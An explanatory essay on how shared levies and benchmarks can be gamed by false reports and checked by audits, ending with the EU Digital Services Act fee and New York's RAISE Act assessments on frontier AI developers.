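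Moulin's result covers many more rules than the ordinary median. It requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite number and likes the result less the further it moves from that number in either direction. Each person reports only their favourite. Among rules that treat everyone alike and never choose a number that everyone would agree to change, the strategyproof ones are exactly those that add n − 1 fixed numbers to the n reports and take the median. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes these fixed numbers as phantom voters. With two phantoms at zero, the tenants get the lowest of their three requests, 18. Every order statistic is therefore one of Moulin's rules, but the mean and the trimmed mean are not.

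A tenant can gain by misreporting if the condition on preferences fails. Suppose the tenant who wants 23 would rather have 18 than 20, perhaps because a very cold building would force the landlord to replace the boiler. That tenant can lower the median from 20 to 18 by claiming to want zero.

Moulin's theorem also concerns reports of the outcome each participant prefers, while regulators usually ask for facts. A bank that profits from a low LIBOR prefers the lowest possible rate. A median gives it no reason to misstate that preference, but the panel asked for its borrowing cost, so the theorem doesn't imply that a median would have produced honest quotes.

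Another problem arises when an owner's report also determines that owner's charge. Suppose the district estimates the total value of its four properties as four times the median report, and divides 40 by that estimate to set the rate. If one owner declares 50 instead of 100, the median stays at 100 and the rate stays at 10%. The honest owners still pay 10 each, but the liar pays 5 and the district collects only 35. Using the median stops the burden from shifting to the honest owners and makes the levy close to a fixed-rate tax, but it also raises the liar's saving from 4.29 to 5. Moulin's theorem doesn't apply here because each owner cares about its bill, which depends on its own report as well as the shared rate.

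### Leaving out a reporter's own figure

If a regulator sets a monopoly's price to match its costs, the monopoly gains little by cutting them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed a leave-one-out rule instead, which bases each monopoly's price on the costs of identical firms and ignores its own.

If four similar hospitals each spend 100 per treatment and the regulator pays each one the average cost of the other three, a hospital that cuts its cost to 90 still receives 100 and keeps the 10. If the regulator averaged all four, that hospital would receive 97.5 and keep 7.5. Shleifer proposed leaving out each firm's own cost, and showed that each firm then chooses the level of cost reduction that is best for society. He extended the scheme to firms with observable differences, and noted that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals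 in a very similar way.

The same rule removes one motive for false reports. A hospital that claims to spend 130 doesn't increase its own payment, although the other three now receive 110 each. Similarly, a dirty plant couldn't loosen its own Clean Air Act limit by exaggerating its emissions if that limit were based only on other plants.

A leave-one-out rule does not stop a plant from under-reporting to burden its rivals, and in a small pool it makes this easier. In the earlier category, five plants emit 10, 10, 12, 14 and 14. If each must meet the average of the other four, the plant at 12 has a limit of 12. If one of the plants at 10 reports 2, that limit falls by 2, compared with 1.6 under a five-plant average, because each report counts for a quarter instead of a fifth. Even when every plant reports honestly, the cleanest plants must meet a limit of 12.5 and the dirtiest 11.5, which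 a regulator might struggle to defend as equal treatment.

The results are worse in a fixed-sum levy. Suppose the district sets each owner's rate from an estimated total, found by adding up the other three reports and multiplying by 4/3. When all four owners truthfully declare 100, each still faces a rate of 10%. But under-reporting no longer raises an owner's own rate, so the saving on the first hidden unit rises from t(1 − s) to t, or from 0.075 to 0.10.

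If one owner declares 50, it pays 5. For each honest owner, the other three reports add up to 250, which the district scales up to 333. Their rate is therefore 12%, and they pay 12 each instead of 11.43 under the ordinary levy. The district collects 41, which is 1 too much.

The district can collect a surplus even when every owner reports honestly. If the owners have property worth 100, 100, 100 and 300, the small owners pay 6 each and the large one pays 30, for a total of 48. Under this formula, the payments add up to 40 only when all the reports are equal, and otherwise exceed it. The district could refund the surplus in proportion to each owner's report, but each report would then affect its owner's net rate again.

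Charging everyone an equal share, T/n, would remove both incentives because nobody's report would affect any bill, but the owner of a shed would then pay as much as the owner of a factory.

### Collusion among a few reporters

Trimming protects a result only while the liars are fewer than the authority expected. In the example with eight quotes, suppose the three highest banks all quote 1.00. The calculation drops only two of those quotes, so the third enters the average and the trimmed mean falls from 2.035 to 1.758. The median falls only to 2.005, and a fourth bank would have to lie before a false quote entered its calculation.

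A different rule can work better when the lies are subtler. Eisl and colleagues found that when three banks in the Australian panel copied the highest existing quote, the median moved furthest and the plain mean least. With seven banks, three false high quotes push the median from the fourth-lowest honest quote to the highest. The median is therefore a good defence against a lone liar or an absurd figure, but a poor one against three banks out of seven whose false quotes stay within the normal range, and only a larger panel helps in that case.

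Leave-one-out rules also do little to discourage collusion. If the four hospitals agree to report costs of 110 instead of 100, the regulator pays each of them 110. A hospital that reports its true cost still receives 110, because its payment depends on what the other three report. It therefore has no financial reason to break the agreement unless it fears an audit, though it might do so to hurt the other three.

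*Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002) models such agreements between firms that must agree before they learn their private information and can't communicate afterward. In this model, collusion harms society only if the firms can commit to paying one another. Without such payments, a firm has little reason to distort its report when doing so hurts it and helps the others. The UBS case only partly fits this condition, because the corrupt payments went to brokers for trying to influence the panel banks' quotes, not to the banks themselves.

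In an earlier version of the paper, Tangerås found that a regulator responding to collusion should give highly productive firms stronger incentives to cut costs, and less productive firms weaker ones, than under a scheme that ignores collusion. He also found that collusion remains costly when the firms' private information is almost perfectly correlated. Comparing reports ought to work best in that case, because one honest report would show that the others were false.

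Regulators may also make collusion more likely by pushing profits down. The experimental study *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* compares two payment schemes to illustrate the hypothesis that firms which meet repeatedly are more likely to collude when they earn little by competing.

A fixed-sum levy leaves less room for collusion, because the payers can't reduce their combined bill. If two of the four owners agree to declare 50 each, the rate rises to 13.3% and they pay 6.67 each, while the two honest owners pay 13.33 each. If all four join in, nobody gains. Colluding owners can therefore gain only at the expense of the others, who are likely to notice in a small pool.

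### Publishing totals without revealing the figures

An authority that promises to keep individual figures secret may be unable to when the pool is tiny. If two firms share a levy and the authority publishes the total, each can subtract its own report and learn the other's exactly. With three firms, any two can combine their figures to work out the third's. Even in a large pool, the total nearly reveals the figure of a firm that accounts for 90% of it.

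Withholding the total doesn't help much. An owner who reports 100 and is billed 11.43 knows that the rate is 11.43%. If the district's budget of 40 is public, the owner can divide it by the rate to find that reports total 350, so the other three reported 250 between them. The district could keep this secret only by hiding its budget or how it calculates bills.

This leakage can help honest reporters. An owner who knows roughly what the neighbouring properties are worth can tell that about 50 is missing, though not which neighbour hid it. The owner also has more to recover by complaining when the pool is small. But colluding owners can use the same arithmetic to check whether their partners have kept to the agreement, and competitors can use it to get commercial information they otherwise couldn't.

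LIBOR's administrator published each bank's quote daily in the hope that public scrutiny would keep banks honest. HM Treasury concluded that this did more harm than good. A bank could use the previous day's quotes to estimate how far its own would move the rate, and it had a reason to quote low to avoid looking weak. The Treasury recommended waiting at least three months before publishing individual quotes, while letting the administrator and the regulator see them immediately. Such a delay would help less with a yearly levy than with a rate that changes every day, because a competitor's figure from three months ago is still current, and a reporter planning to lie can use it to predict next year's total.

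## Audits and other checks on the reports

A median or a leave-one-out rule can limit how far one false report moves a shared rate, but an owner still saves money by reporting less than it should. To stop that, the authority has to make the expected penalty for each hidden unit (the chance of discovery times the penalty) larger than the amount saved by hiding it.

In the four-owner district, an owner whose neighbours report honestly saves up to 0.10 per hidden unit, so the expected penalty must exceed 0.10 per hidden unit to deter lies of every size. If the district inspects one owner a year at random, the penalty must exceed 0.40 per hidden unit, four times the tax rate. If inspectors find only half of what an owner has hidden, the penalty must exceed 0.80 per unit found.

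Regulators often fall short of this because they have few inspectors and the law caps their fines. *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation* (Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà, 2021) reproduced this shortfall in an experiment on pollution fees. Participants paid 2.5 for each unit of emissions they reported and 3 for each hidden unit that an audit uncovered. The regulator audited one participant in three, so the expected penalty for each hidden unit was only 1. For the expected penalty to match the fee, the regulator would have needed to raise the penalty to 7.5 or audit five participants out of every six.

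Under a fixed-sum levy, catching a liar doesn't by itself help the people who overpaid. If the district discovers that an owner hid 50 and sends the fine to the general treasury, each neighbour has still overpaid by 1.43. To repay them, the district has to recalculate the bills and refund the difference.

Audits can also change what people report in later years, but not always for the better. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that face-to-face audits generally had strong positive effects on later compliance, while audits by post sometimes reduced it, perhaps because some taxpayers learned from them how little the tax office checks. An authority that doubles its number of audits by switching to letters may not deter more lying.

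### Competing to avoid an audit

When audits are random, what an owner reports doesn't affect its chance of being audited. A *relative audit* makes that chance depend on how the owner's report compares with the others. If the number of audits is fixed, an owner that reports a higher figure lowers its own chance of being audited and raises everyone else's.

Goeschl and colleagues used a rule of this kind for groups of three. Nobody had a reason to emit more than 100 units, so the regulator measured how far each report r fell below 100. The chance of an audit for participant 1 was

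1/3 + λ ln[(100 − r₁)²/((100 − r₂)(100 − r₃))],

where λ, about 0.35 in the experiment, sets how strongly the audits respond to the reports. If all three report 64, each has a one-in-three chance of an audit. If one reports 74 instead, its chance drops to about 11% and the other two face about 45% each.

For a participant who emits 90 and reports 64, reporting one more unit costs 2.5 in fees. It saves 1 in expected penalties on that unit, as it would under random audits. It also saves about 1.5 by lowering the chance that an audit exposes the 26 units still hidden, bringing the total saving to 2.5. That extra saving shrinks as a participant becomes more honest, because there is less left to expose. Competition can therefore make reports much more honest with the same number of audits, but in this model it doesn't make them completely honest.

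### Audit tournaments in the laboratory

Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, tested an audit tournament on 120 Purdue University students, who stayed in the same groups of five for 25 periods. Each period, the students chose an output of up to 40 units, which earned them money but imposed a cost on the whole group, and then paid 0.70 for every unit they reported. The computer inspected two of the five. In half of the groups it picked them at random. In the others it estimated each student's output, with an error of up to 17 units either way, and inspected the two whose estimates exceeded their reports by the most.

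The penalty rose more than proportionally with the amount hidden, so students profited most by hiding only part of what they should have reported. In the district, by contrast, larger lies are more profitable. The theory predicted that students would hide 21 units under random audits and 8.9 in the tournament, but on average they hid about 15 and 4.

The table compares these results with those of Goeschl and colleagues, who had 131 participants play seven rounds, with new group members each round. For their study, the table shows average hidden emissions as a share of average actual emissions.

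| Study | Audits per group | Share hidden, random audits | Share hidden, relative audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues | 2 of 5 | 43–44% | 16–18% |
| Goeschl and colleagues, participants can't see one another's emissions | 1 of 3 | 72% | 23% |
| Goeschl and colleagues, participants can see one another's emissions | 1 of 3 | 70% | 34% |

Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee (2011) had earlier tested two similar rules in *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms*. Reporting was again more honest than under random audits, according to Cason and colleagues, and Goeschl and colleagues add that the reports varied less.

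The tournament made the lies smaller but not much rarer. Between 71% and 76% of the students in Cason's tournament groups under-reported in an average period, compared with about 80% under random audits. That would still be a large improvement for a levy, because the burden shift depends on the amount hidden, not on how many people hide it. But an agency that judged its inspectors by how much they uncovered might wrongly conclude that the tournament worked worse, because the students inspected in it had hidden an average of 5.7 units, compared with 15.0 under random audits.

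Some of the tournament's advantage over random audits came from students' mistakes. Under random audits, students concealed everything about four times as often in the last five periods as in the first five, although they could expect less than a third of the profit from the best partial lie. They were also more likely to do this just after an inspection, as if a second one were now less likely. Large firms with accountants would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the tournament's advantage might be smaller for them.

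Cason and colleagues also tested whether shame affected reporting. They showed some groups photographs of their members beside their decisions, along with the true output of anyone the computer had inspected, but this did not significantly change what members reported.

### When competitors can see the truth

Firms in the same industry often know roughly what their rivals emit, even if the regulator doesn't. In theory, this discourages them from polluting. If one firm visibly raises its emissions, its rivals expect it to report more, so they report more themselves to avoid an audit. Their higher reports make an audit of the first firm more likely.

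Goeschl and colleagues calculated that emissions would fall from 90 to 75 units, the socially best level, but that participants would report only 11. A regulator concerned only with pollution could accept that, but one that used the reports to set a shared rate would be working from 15% of the true base. In the experiment, participants emitted about 84 units and reported about 56. *Compliance and Truthfulness* (2023), the published version, also reports that emissions were somewhat above the level of full compliance.

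The participants were much more honest than the model predicted, even under random audits, where reporting nothing would have maximised their expected earnings. The slider on their screens started at the most profitable report, so leaving it untouched can't explain most of the honesty. Goeschl and colleagues suggest that some people dislike lying. It is hard to know how far that applies to a company, where several people prepare the figure and each may feel that the lie isn't theirs.

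### When everyone reports low together

An authority that compares reports only with one another can miss a lie that everyone tells. Alm and McKee (2004), in *Tax compliance as a coordination game*, studied a rule modelled on the way the US tax agency scores returns. Under this rule, according to Tan and Yim (2011) in *Can Strategic Uncertainty Help Deter Tax Evasion?*, a taxpayer's chance of an audit depended on how far their reported income was from the average of the other players' reports.

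If all four owners in the district declare 50, no report stands out, so comparing them gives the district no reason to inspect anyone. But an owner who declares 50 while the rest declare 100 does stand out, so each owner has to guess what the others will do. Random audits make under-reporting risky even when all the owners declare the same amount. According to Tan and Yim, Alm and McKee found that the comparison rule deterred evasion best when combined with some random audits.

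The tournament that Cason and colleagues tested has some protection against collusion, because the computer estimates each student's output separately and always inspects two of the five. If all five agreed to hide the same amount, each would still face a 40% chance of inspection. Their most profitable agreement would be to hide 21 units each, the same amount the theory predicts under random audits. Collusion would therefore cancel the benefit of the tournament but wouldn't leave the regulator worse off than random audits would.

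The congestion effect, in which each cheat lowers the others' risk of an audit, does not require them to agree to cheat. Tan and Yim tested it with groups of eight participants, each given an income of €25 or €10. A high earner who claimed to be a low earner saved €10 in tax, but had to pay that €10 plus a €10 fine if an audit caught them. Cheating therefore saved money on average when the chance of an audit was below 50%. The tax office audited at most two of the people who claimed a low income.

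The two versions of the experiment differed in how likely participants were to have a low income, which affected the chance that a cheat would be audited. When each participant had a 50% chance of a high income, a lone cheat in an honest group faced an audit risk of about 49%, so cheating was more profitable than honesty whatever the others did. With a 90% chance of a high income, a lone cheat's risk was about 95%, but if all eight participants reported a low income, each faced a risk of 25%. A group in this version could therefore settle on either honesty or evasion.

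Tan and Yim found that the limit of two audits worked about as well as a constant 40% audit chance in the first version and better in the second. Participants under the limit evidently didn't all expect one another to under-report. They also became more honest immediately after an audit, whereas those facing the constant chance became less honest.

These studies got different results mainly because the authority checks reports against different things. A separate estimate for each reporter, even a rough one, lets the authority detect an individual lie when everyone else is lying too, which an average of the reports does not. Without that estimate, the outcome depends more on what people expect of one another. Most participants also had little chance to form those expectations by talking, and Goeschl's participants never met the same partner twice.

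### A handful of large firms

Theory gives some support for relative audits of competing companies. Cason and colleagues summarise a 2009 model by Bayer and Cowell in which a firm's chance of an audit depends on its observable actions relative to those of others in the same market. In the model, this rule reduces tax evasion and makes the market more efficient. But Cason and colleagues also cite a model by Oestreich in which, compared with random audits, mild competition over reports lowers emissions and intense competition raises them.

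Relative audits would probably work less well on companies that share a levy than on the students, because the companies meet repeatedly, can talk to one another, and have more to gain from learning how the regulator picks its targets. Goeschl and colleagues note that companies able to see one another's activity might use this information to collude.

Firms also differ in size. Suppose one firm has a true value of 300 and four others have 100 each, and the regulator's estimates can be wrong by up to 17% either way. If all five report honestly and the regulator inspects the one with the largest gap between estimate and report, the large firm has a 40% chance of inspection and each small one has 15%, because the same percentage error produces a larger gap for a larger firm. Ranking the gaps as percentages would fix that, but a large firm that hid 5% of its value (15 units) would then be less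 likely to be inspected than a small one that hid 10% (10 units), even though it had shifted more cost onto the others. Cason and colleagues suggest grouping similar firms, which isn't possible with only five.

A regulator with five firms could audit all of them every year, which is simpler than using relative audits. Relative audits are useful when inspectors are scarce, but a small pool needs few inspections. The harder problem may be the quality of each audit. If auditors can find only a tenth of what a firm hides, the chance of discovery is 10% even when the regulator audits every firm, and choosing targets more cleverly can't raise it.

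### Choosing whom to audit from unverified data

Tax offices often use one part of a return to decide how closely to check another. For instance, a firm's reported payroll or research spending might suggest how much profit it should be making. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, November 2026) examines theoretically what happens when firms can falsify that information too.

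In their model, each firm reports its profit and a class that is correlated with profit. The tax office audits profit reports below a cutoff often enough to deter lying there, and does not audit higher ones. A firm whose true profit is above the cutoff therefore reports exactly the cutoff. The office would like to set higher cutoffs for classes that usually make larger profits. But if it never checks the class, a profitable firm can claim to belong to a low-profit class and report that class's cutoff.

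The paper works through a numerical illustration with three classes. The *tax gap* is the tax that firms owe but don't pay.

| How the tax office treats the class data | Tax gap |
|---|---|
| Uses the data, and firms report their class truthfully | 0.140 |
| Uses the data and pays to verify it | 0.148 |
| Ignores the data | 0.151 |
| Uses the data without verifying it | 0.186 |

When firms state their classes truthfully, the office sets cutoffs of 0.144, 0.290 and 0.585. If it then stops verifying the classes, every firm that makes more than 0.144 claims the lowest class and reports 0.144. This makes the gap between tax owed and tax collected 23% larger than if the office had ignored the classes and used a single cutoff of 0.290. Revenue changes by a larger percentage. The paper's assumptions imply that firms owe about 0.22 in total, so the office collects about 0.07 if it ignores the classes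 and roughly half that if it trusts them.

That result depends on the tax office never adjusting its cutoff. In the unverified case, the office spends only 0.013 of its audit budget of 0.050, because few reports fall below the cutoff of 0.144. A real tax office would presumably notice the unspent money and the many firms reporting the same profit, and raise the cutoff. So 0.186 is better read as the cost of never revising the plan than as a forecast.

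Verification recovers about a third of the benefit that truthful data would bring, even though checking a firm's class costs only 3% as much as a profit audit. The office pays for the checks out of its audit budget and also narrows the differences between its cutoffs. If a check cost more than about 6% as much as a profit audit, or if the classes didn't differ much in profit, the office would do best to ignore the data. Hämäläinen and colleagues chose the baseline numbers partly so that the office would use both kinds of check, and they don't estimate any country's tax gap.

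In this model the treasury bears the cost of lies, but under a pooled levy the other payers would. UK packaging producers, for example, can already save money by reporting plastic as card. If the regulators inspected reports of plastic more closely than reports of card, producers would have a second reason to do this, and the regulators would have to check the material as well as the weight.

### Checking against a known total

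Sometimes an authority can measure the total but not the individual figures, as with the bank deposits in Ohio. It can then tell that somebody has under-reported, but not who.

Suppose an aerial survey shows that the district's four properties are worth 400, which is 50 more than their owners reported. Scaling every report up by 400/350 wouldn't change any owner's share, so every bill would stay the same. The district could instead use the survey to set the rate at 10%, but the levy would then work like a fixed-rate tax and leave the district 5 short. This would protect the honest owners only if somebody else covered the shortfall.

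Another possibility is to charge everyone based on the total. The economist Kathleen Segerson proposed this for farm pollution in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988). A regulator can measure the pollution in a lake but often can't trace it to a particular farm. Under her *ambient charge*, every farm pays according to how far pollution in the whole lake exceeds a target, and receives money if pollution falls below it. Each farm has the right incentive because it faces the full cost of the damage from one more unit of pollution, not just a share.

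Segerson's charge was for pollution, but the district could apply the same idea to false reports. Suppose it charges every owner 0.12 for each unit missing from the total. An owner who hides 50 units then saves 4.29 on the levy but pays 6 for the missing units, so under-reporting loses money, and the district doesn't need to find out who did it. If the owners split the 0.12 instead, the one who hid the units would pay only 1.50 and would still gain.

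Honest owners pay for this method whenever the deterrent fails. If one owner hides 50 anyway, each of the others pays 17.43, of which 11.43 is the levy and 6 is for that owner's false report. An owner whose shed is worth 10 would also pay the 6, which is several times their normal bill. Courts and voters might reasonably object to punishing people for what their neighbours did.

Errors in the total cause similar problems. If the survey values the four properties at 420 when they are worth 400, every honest owner pays an extra 2.40. The problem is worse for a lake, because rain and temperature change the pollution from month to month. One reporter's exaggeration can also hide another's under-report, because only the sum is checked.

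The charge also doesn't rule out a bad outcome in which everyone lies. If the other three owners declare nothing, an owner who tells the truth pays the whole levy of 40 plus the charge for the 300 they left out. Declaring nothing costs that owner less, even though all four then pay 58 each. Under Segerson's original charge, by contrast, farms that collude may cut pollution by more than the damage justifies, because they count the payments to all of them.

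An outside figure for each reporter is far more useful than an outside total because the authority can use it to identify a particular report to check. Such figures could come from third-party counts of a platform's users or independent verification of an AI developer's compute. An authority with only a total can still use it to decide when to look more closely, and could audit everyone in a pool of four.

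### What a paying bank may see

The other payers have the most to gain from exposing a false report, but they usually can't see the report. A dispute over the EU's Single Resolution Fund tested how much they are entitled to see. Banks pay into the fund, which helps wind down failing banks in the countries that share a banking supervisor. While the fund was being built up, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that runs it, set a total for each year and divided it among the banks. Each bank's contribution depended on its size and its riskiness relative to the others, so the charge was a fixed-sum levy with a risk adjustment.

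Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German public bank, challenged its contribution for 2017. It argued that it couldn't check the amount because the calculation used confidential data from other banks. In 2020 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the decision setting the contribution as it applied to the bank. The court also held that parts of the European Commission's rules were unlawful because they made the calculation impossible to check.

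The Commission and the Board appealed in joined cases C-584/20 P and C-621/20 P, and in July 2021 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's rules. The Court said that a public authority must explain its decisions but also protect business secrets, so a bank has no right to all the data it would need to verify its contribution completely. The Board must still give banks enough general information to follow the calculation, including combined and anonymous figures about other banks. It hadn't done this in 2017, so the Court annulled the decision as it applied to Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, while keeping its effects in place for up to six months so that the Board could replace it.

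To adjust payments for risk, the Board ranked the banks on each measure of risk and sorted them into groups of equal size, called *bins*. A bank in a riskier bin paid more. The Court said the Board could, for example, disclose the boundaries of the bins. A bank could then compare its own figure with the boundaries and check that the Board had put it in the right bin.

Looking up the boundary between bins lets a bank catch a mistake in the Board's sorting, but not another bank's false report. Suppose six banks have risk figures of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the three highest go into the riskier bin. If the bank at 6 reports 1, the reported figures become 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the honest bank at 3 moves into the riskier bin. When that bank checks the new boundary, it will find that the Board applied the rule correctly. Only someone who can see and test the false figure can discover why the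 bank is paying more.

More than 3,000 banks contributed to the fund, so a boundary revealed almost nothing about any one of them. In a pool of six, each boundary would lie between two firms' figures, and an industry insider could probably guess which firms. Payers in a small pool may therefore need an independent auditor who can see every report and tell them whether the audit found errors, without disclosing the figures.

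## Oversight fees shared by a few technology companies

The European Commission already charges a few technology companies each year for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online content. The fee covers supervision of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on two disputes over the fee, explains that each company's share depends on its services' average monthly users. The charge is therefore a fixed-sum levy with users as the base.

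If supervision costs €50 million and three platforms have 200 million, 200 million and 100 million users, they owe €20 million, €20 million and €10 million. The law also limits each company's fee to 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. If one of the larger platforms earned €10 billion, it pays at most €5 million, and the other two split the remaining €45 million, paying €30 million and €15 million. A company that made a loss pays nothing. If that larger platform had made a loss, the other two would pay €33.3 million and €16.7 million, two-thirds more than they would without the limit, even though nobody reported anything false. If every company reaches its limit, the Commission has to find the rest elsewhere.

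The limit also changes which figure a company would benefit from understating. A platform that has reached its limit doesn't save anything by reporting slightly fewer users. It could save €0.5 million by reporting €1 billion less profit, and the other platforms would pay the difference. Few companies would tell their shareholders they had earned €1 billion less just to save €0.5 million, so this motive is probably weak.

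### The dispute over counting users

Platforms must publish their own user numbers at least every six months, but they can reasonably count users in different ways. For example, each has to decide how to count visitors who never log in, or someone who uses both a phone and a laptop. For the 2023 fee, the Commission estimated every platform's users with a common method and data from third-party operators. If it had charged by the platforms' own figures, a platform that counted narrowly would have shifted costs to the others without lying.

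Meta and TikTok challenged the result. TikTok argued that the outside estimates were too high and counted people twice if they switched between devices. Such an error matters only if it affects some platforms more than others, for instance because TikTok's users switch devices more often than other platforms' users.

Meta objected that loss-making companies paid nothing even if they had many users, which left the others to pay more. It also objected that the limit on its fee was calculated from the income of its whole group instead of the subsidiary that runs Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The group earned $23.2 billion in 2022, so the 0.05% limit was about $11.6 million. A smaller income would have lowered Meta's limit and could have left more for the other platforms to pay.

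On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' fees. It held that the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a type of EU legislation that the European Parliament or national governments can block. The Commission had instead attached the method to its decisions on individual companies. The annulment didn't depend on whether the estimates were accurate, so the judgments did not resolve TikTok's complaint about double counting in practice.

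The court found no error that affected the companies' obligation to pay, and it kept the fees in force while the Commission corrected the procedure. The Commission had up to 12 months after the judgments became final to do so. Either side could appeal within two months and ten days of being notified, so without an appeal the deadline for the correction would have fallen in late November 2026. The court's reasoning seems to allow the Commission to use third-party data again, as long as a delegated act sets out the method.

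### New York's assessment

New York will charge AI developers in a similar way under its RAISE Act. Section 1428(4) of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which mainly supervises banks and insurers, to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they give DFS broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

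A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the companies that must register. How much each company pays depends partly on how many companies are above both cut-offs.

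These developers must file a disclosure statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside DFS. The statement lists their names, addresses, main owners and contact people. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes hands. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that they must also send DIGIT quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks.

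The law doesn't specify what the "pro rata" shares are proportional to. Developers don't have to include revenue or training compute in their disclosure statements, although DIGIT can ask for more information. In late November 2026, when registration was already open, the National Law Review advised developers to plan for assessment payments but gave no formula for them. DFS could set the formula through its rulemaking power, and the EU judgments suggest that it would be wise to do so before it sends the first bills. Those judgments don't bind New York, but a developer there could also object to a formula that first appeared on its bill.

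DFS already divides its other costs in more than one way. Under the state law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, insurers based in New York pay for their own supervision in proportion to the premiums they collected in the state the previous calendar year. For banks and virtual-currency firms, the head of DFS chooses proportions that are "just and reasonable". DFS adopted a separate regulation to charge digital-asset firms, according to CoinGeek. This older law doesn't mention AI developers, so DFS could copy the insurance formula or create a new one.

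The insurance formula works fairly well because premiums are the main business of every insurer and have to appear in its accounts. Insurers pay in instalments based on estimated costs. Once DFS knows the actual costs, it refunds any overpayment or credits it to the insurer's next bill. DFS could use the same procedure to repay honest AI developers after discovering a false report, but only if it recalculated every developer's share.

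### Equal shares, revenue or compute

In this hypothetical example, DFS has to recover $10 million from five developers, A to E. Their training compute, in arbitrary units, is 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5. Their annual revenues are $30 billion, $400 billion, $50 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. Developer B is a conglomerate that earns most of its money from other businesses. The table shows the bills in millions of dollars.

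| Developer | Equal shares | By revenue | By compute, all honest | By compute, A reports 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| B | 2.00 | 8.00 | 2.50 | 3.125 |
| C | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| D | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| E | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

If DFS divides the cost in proportion to reported compute and A reports 20 instead of 40, the reported total falls from 100 to 80. A pays $2.5 million instead of $4 million, and every other developer's bill rises by 25%.

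Equal shares would prevent this, but a developer could still shift costs by staying off the register. If one of the five stayed off, the others would each pay $2.5 million instead of $2 million, also a 25% increase. But an unregistered company is much easier to notice than an unreported training run, especially since the law requires DIGIT to publish a list of the developers that have filed. The main objection to equal shares is that E would pay four times as much as it would under honest reporting of compute. That might be acceptable for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but $2 million would be about 0.4% of revenue for a company that had just passed $500 million.

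Revenue is easier to verify than compute because auditors already examine it. The law also uses revenue to define large developers, so DFS will need some evidence of it anyway. But if fees were based on total revenue, B would pay 80% of the cost because it sells many things besides AI, even though A trains more. Charging only for AI revenue would fit the fee's purpose better, but a company that adds an AI assistant to its office software would then have to decide how much of the subscription price to count as AI revenue. Telephone companies face the same problem when they sell calls and internet access together. DFS would face a similar problem if it copied the insurance formula exactly and counted only New York revenue, because a customer in one state may use a model that runs in another.

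Compute is the basis most closely tied to the law's threshold, and developers that train larger models may need more supervision. But it is also the hardest of these bases for DFS to check, and it may not closely match the amount of oversight work. Reviewing a developer's safety framework could take about as long whether the developer used 10 units of compute or 40. A developer that trained nothing new this year could still have several older models in use and report a serious incident.

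The choice of fee formula changes the bills more than A's under-reporting does. B would pay $8 million under the revenue formula and $2 million under equal shares, a $6 million difference, while A saves only $1.5 million by hiding half its compute. Developers would therefore probably put more effort into arguing about the formula than into falsifying their reports.

DFS could also charge by size band. Developers above 30 units might pay three shares, those from 15 to 30 two shares and the rest one. The five would then have nine shares of about $1.11 million each, and A would pay $3.33 million. If A reported 20, it would drop a band and pay $2.5 million, but the other bills would rise by only 12.5%. A false report of 31 wouldn't save A anything. However, a developer just above a boundary would have a strong reason to report slightly less.

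### What a false report would risk

The RAISE Act's penalty for a false disclosure is $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct it, plus "an amount equal to the assessments owed". The second amount depends on what "owed" means. If it means only the unpaid part of the assessment, A would lose the $1.5 million it had saved, plus $365,000 for a year's delay. Lying would then save A money on average unless the chance of discovery exceeded about 80%. If A had to repay the $1.5 million and also pay its full correct assessment of $4 million as a penalty, on top of the $365,000, lying would save it money on average only if the chance of discovery were below about 26%.

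The state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to submit a compliant document. A court might decide that a false disclosure statement falls under this rule. But the penalties written for false disclosures apply only to information in the disclosure statement. DFS would therefore need to collect the compute or revenue figure in that statement, or create a separate penalty for a false figure submitted another way.

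With only five developers, DFS could check every report each year, but it would add the cost to the assessment. If the checks cost $1.5 million in total, the assessment would rise to $11.5 million, and each bill would be 15% higher than under honest reporting without checks. That is less than the 25% increase from A's undetected lie, but if A were hiding only a few units, checking would cost the others more than it saved them. Basing the fees on something cheaper to check, such as audited revenue, would avoid most of that expense.

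### Money and secrecy

These amounts are small for the companies. A saves $1.5 million, or 0.005% of its $30 billion revenue, and E pays an extra $125,000, or 0.0025% of its $5 billion revenue. A finance department would be unlikely to risk a public scandal for that. Shifting the burden would still be unfair, but it seems unlikely to change how anyone trains or sells a model.

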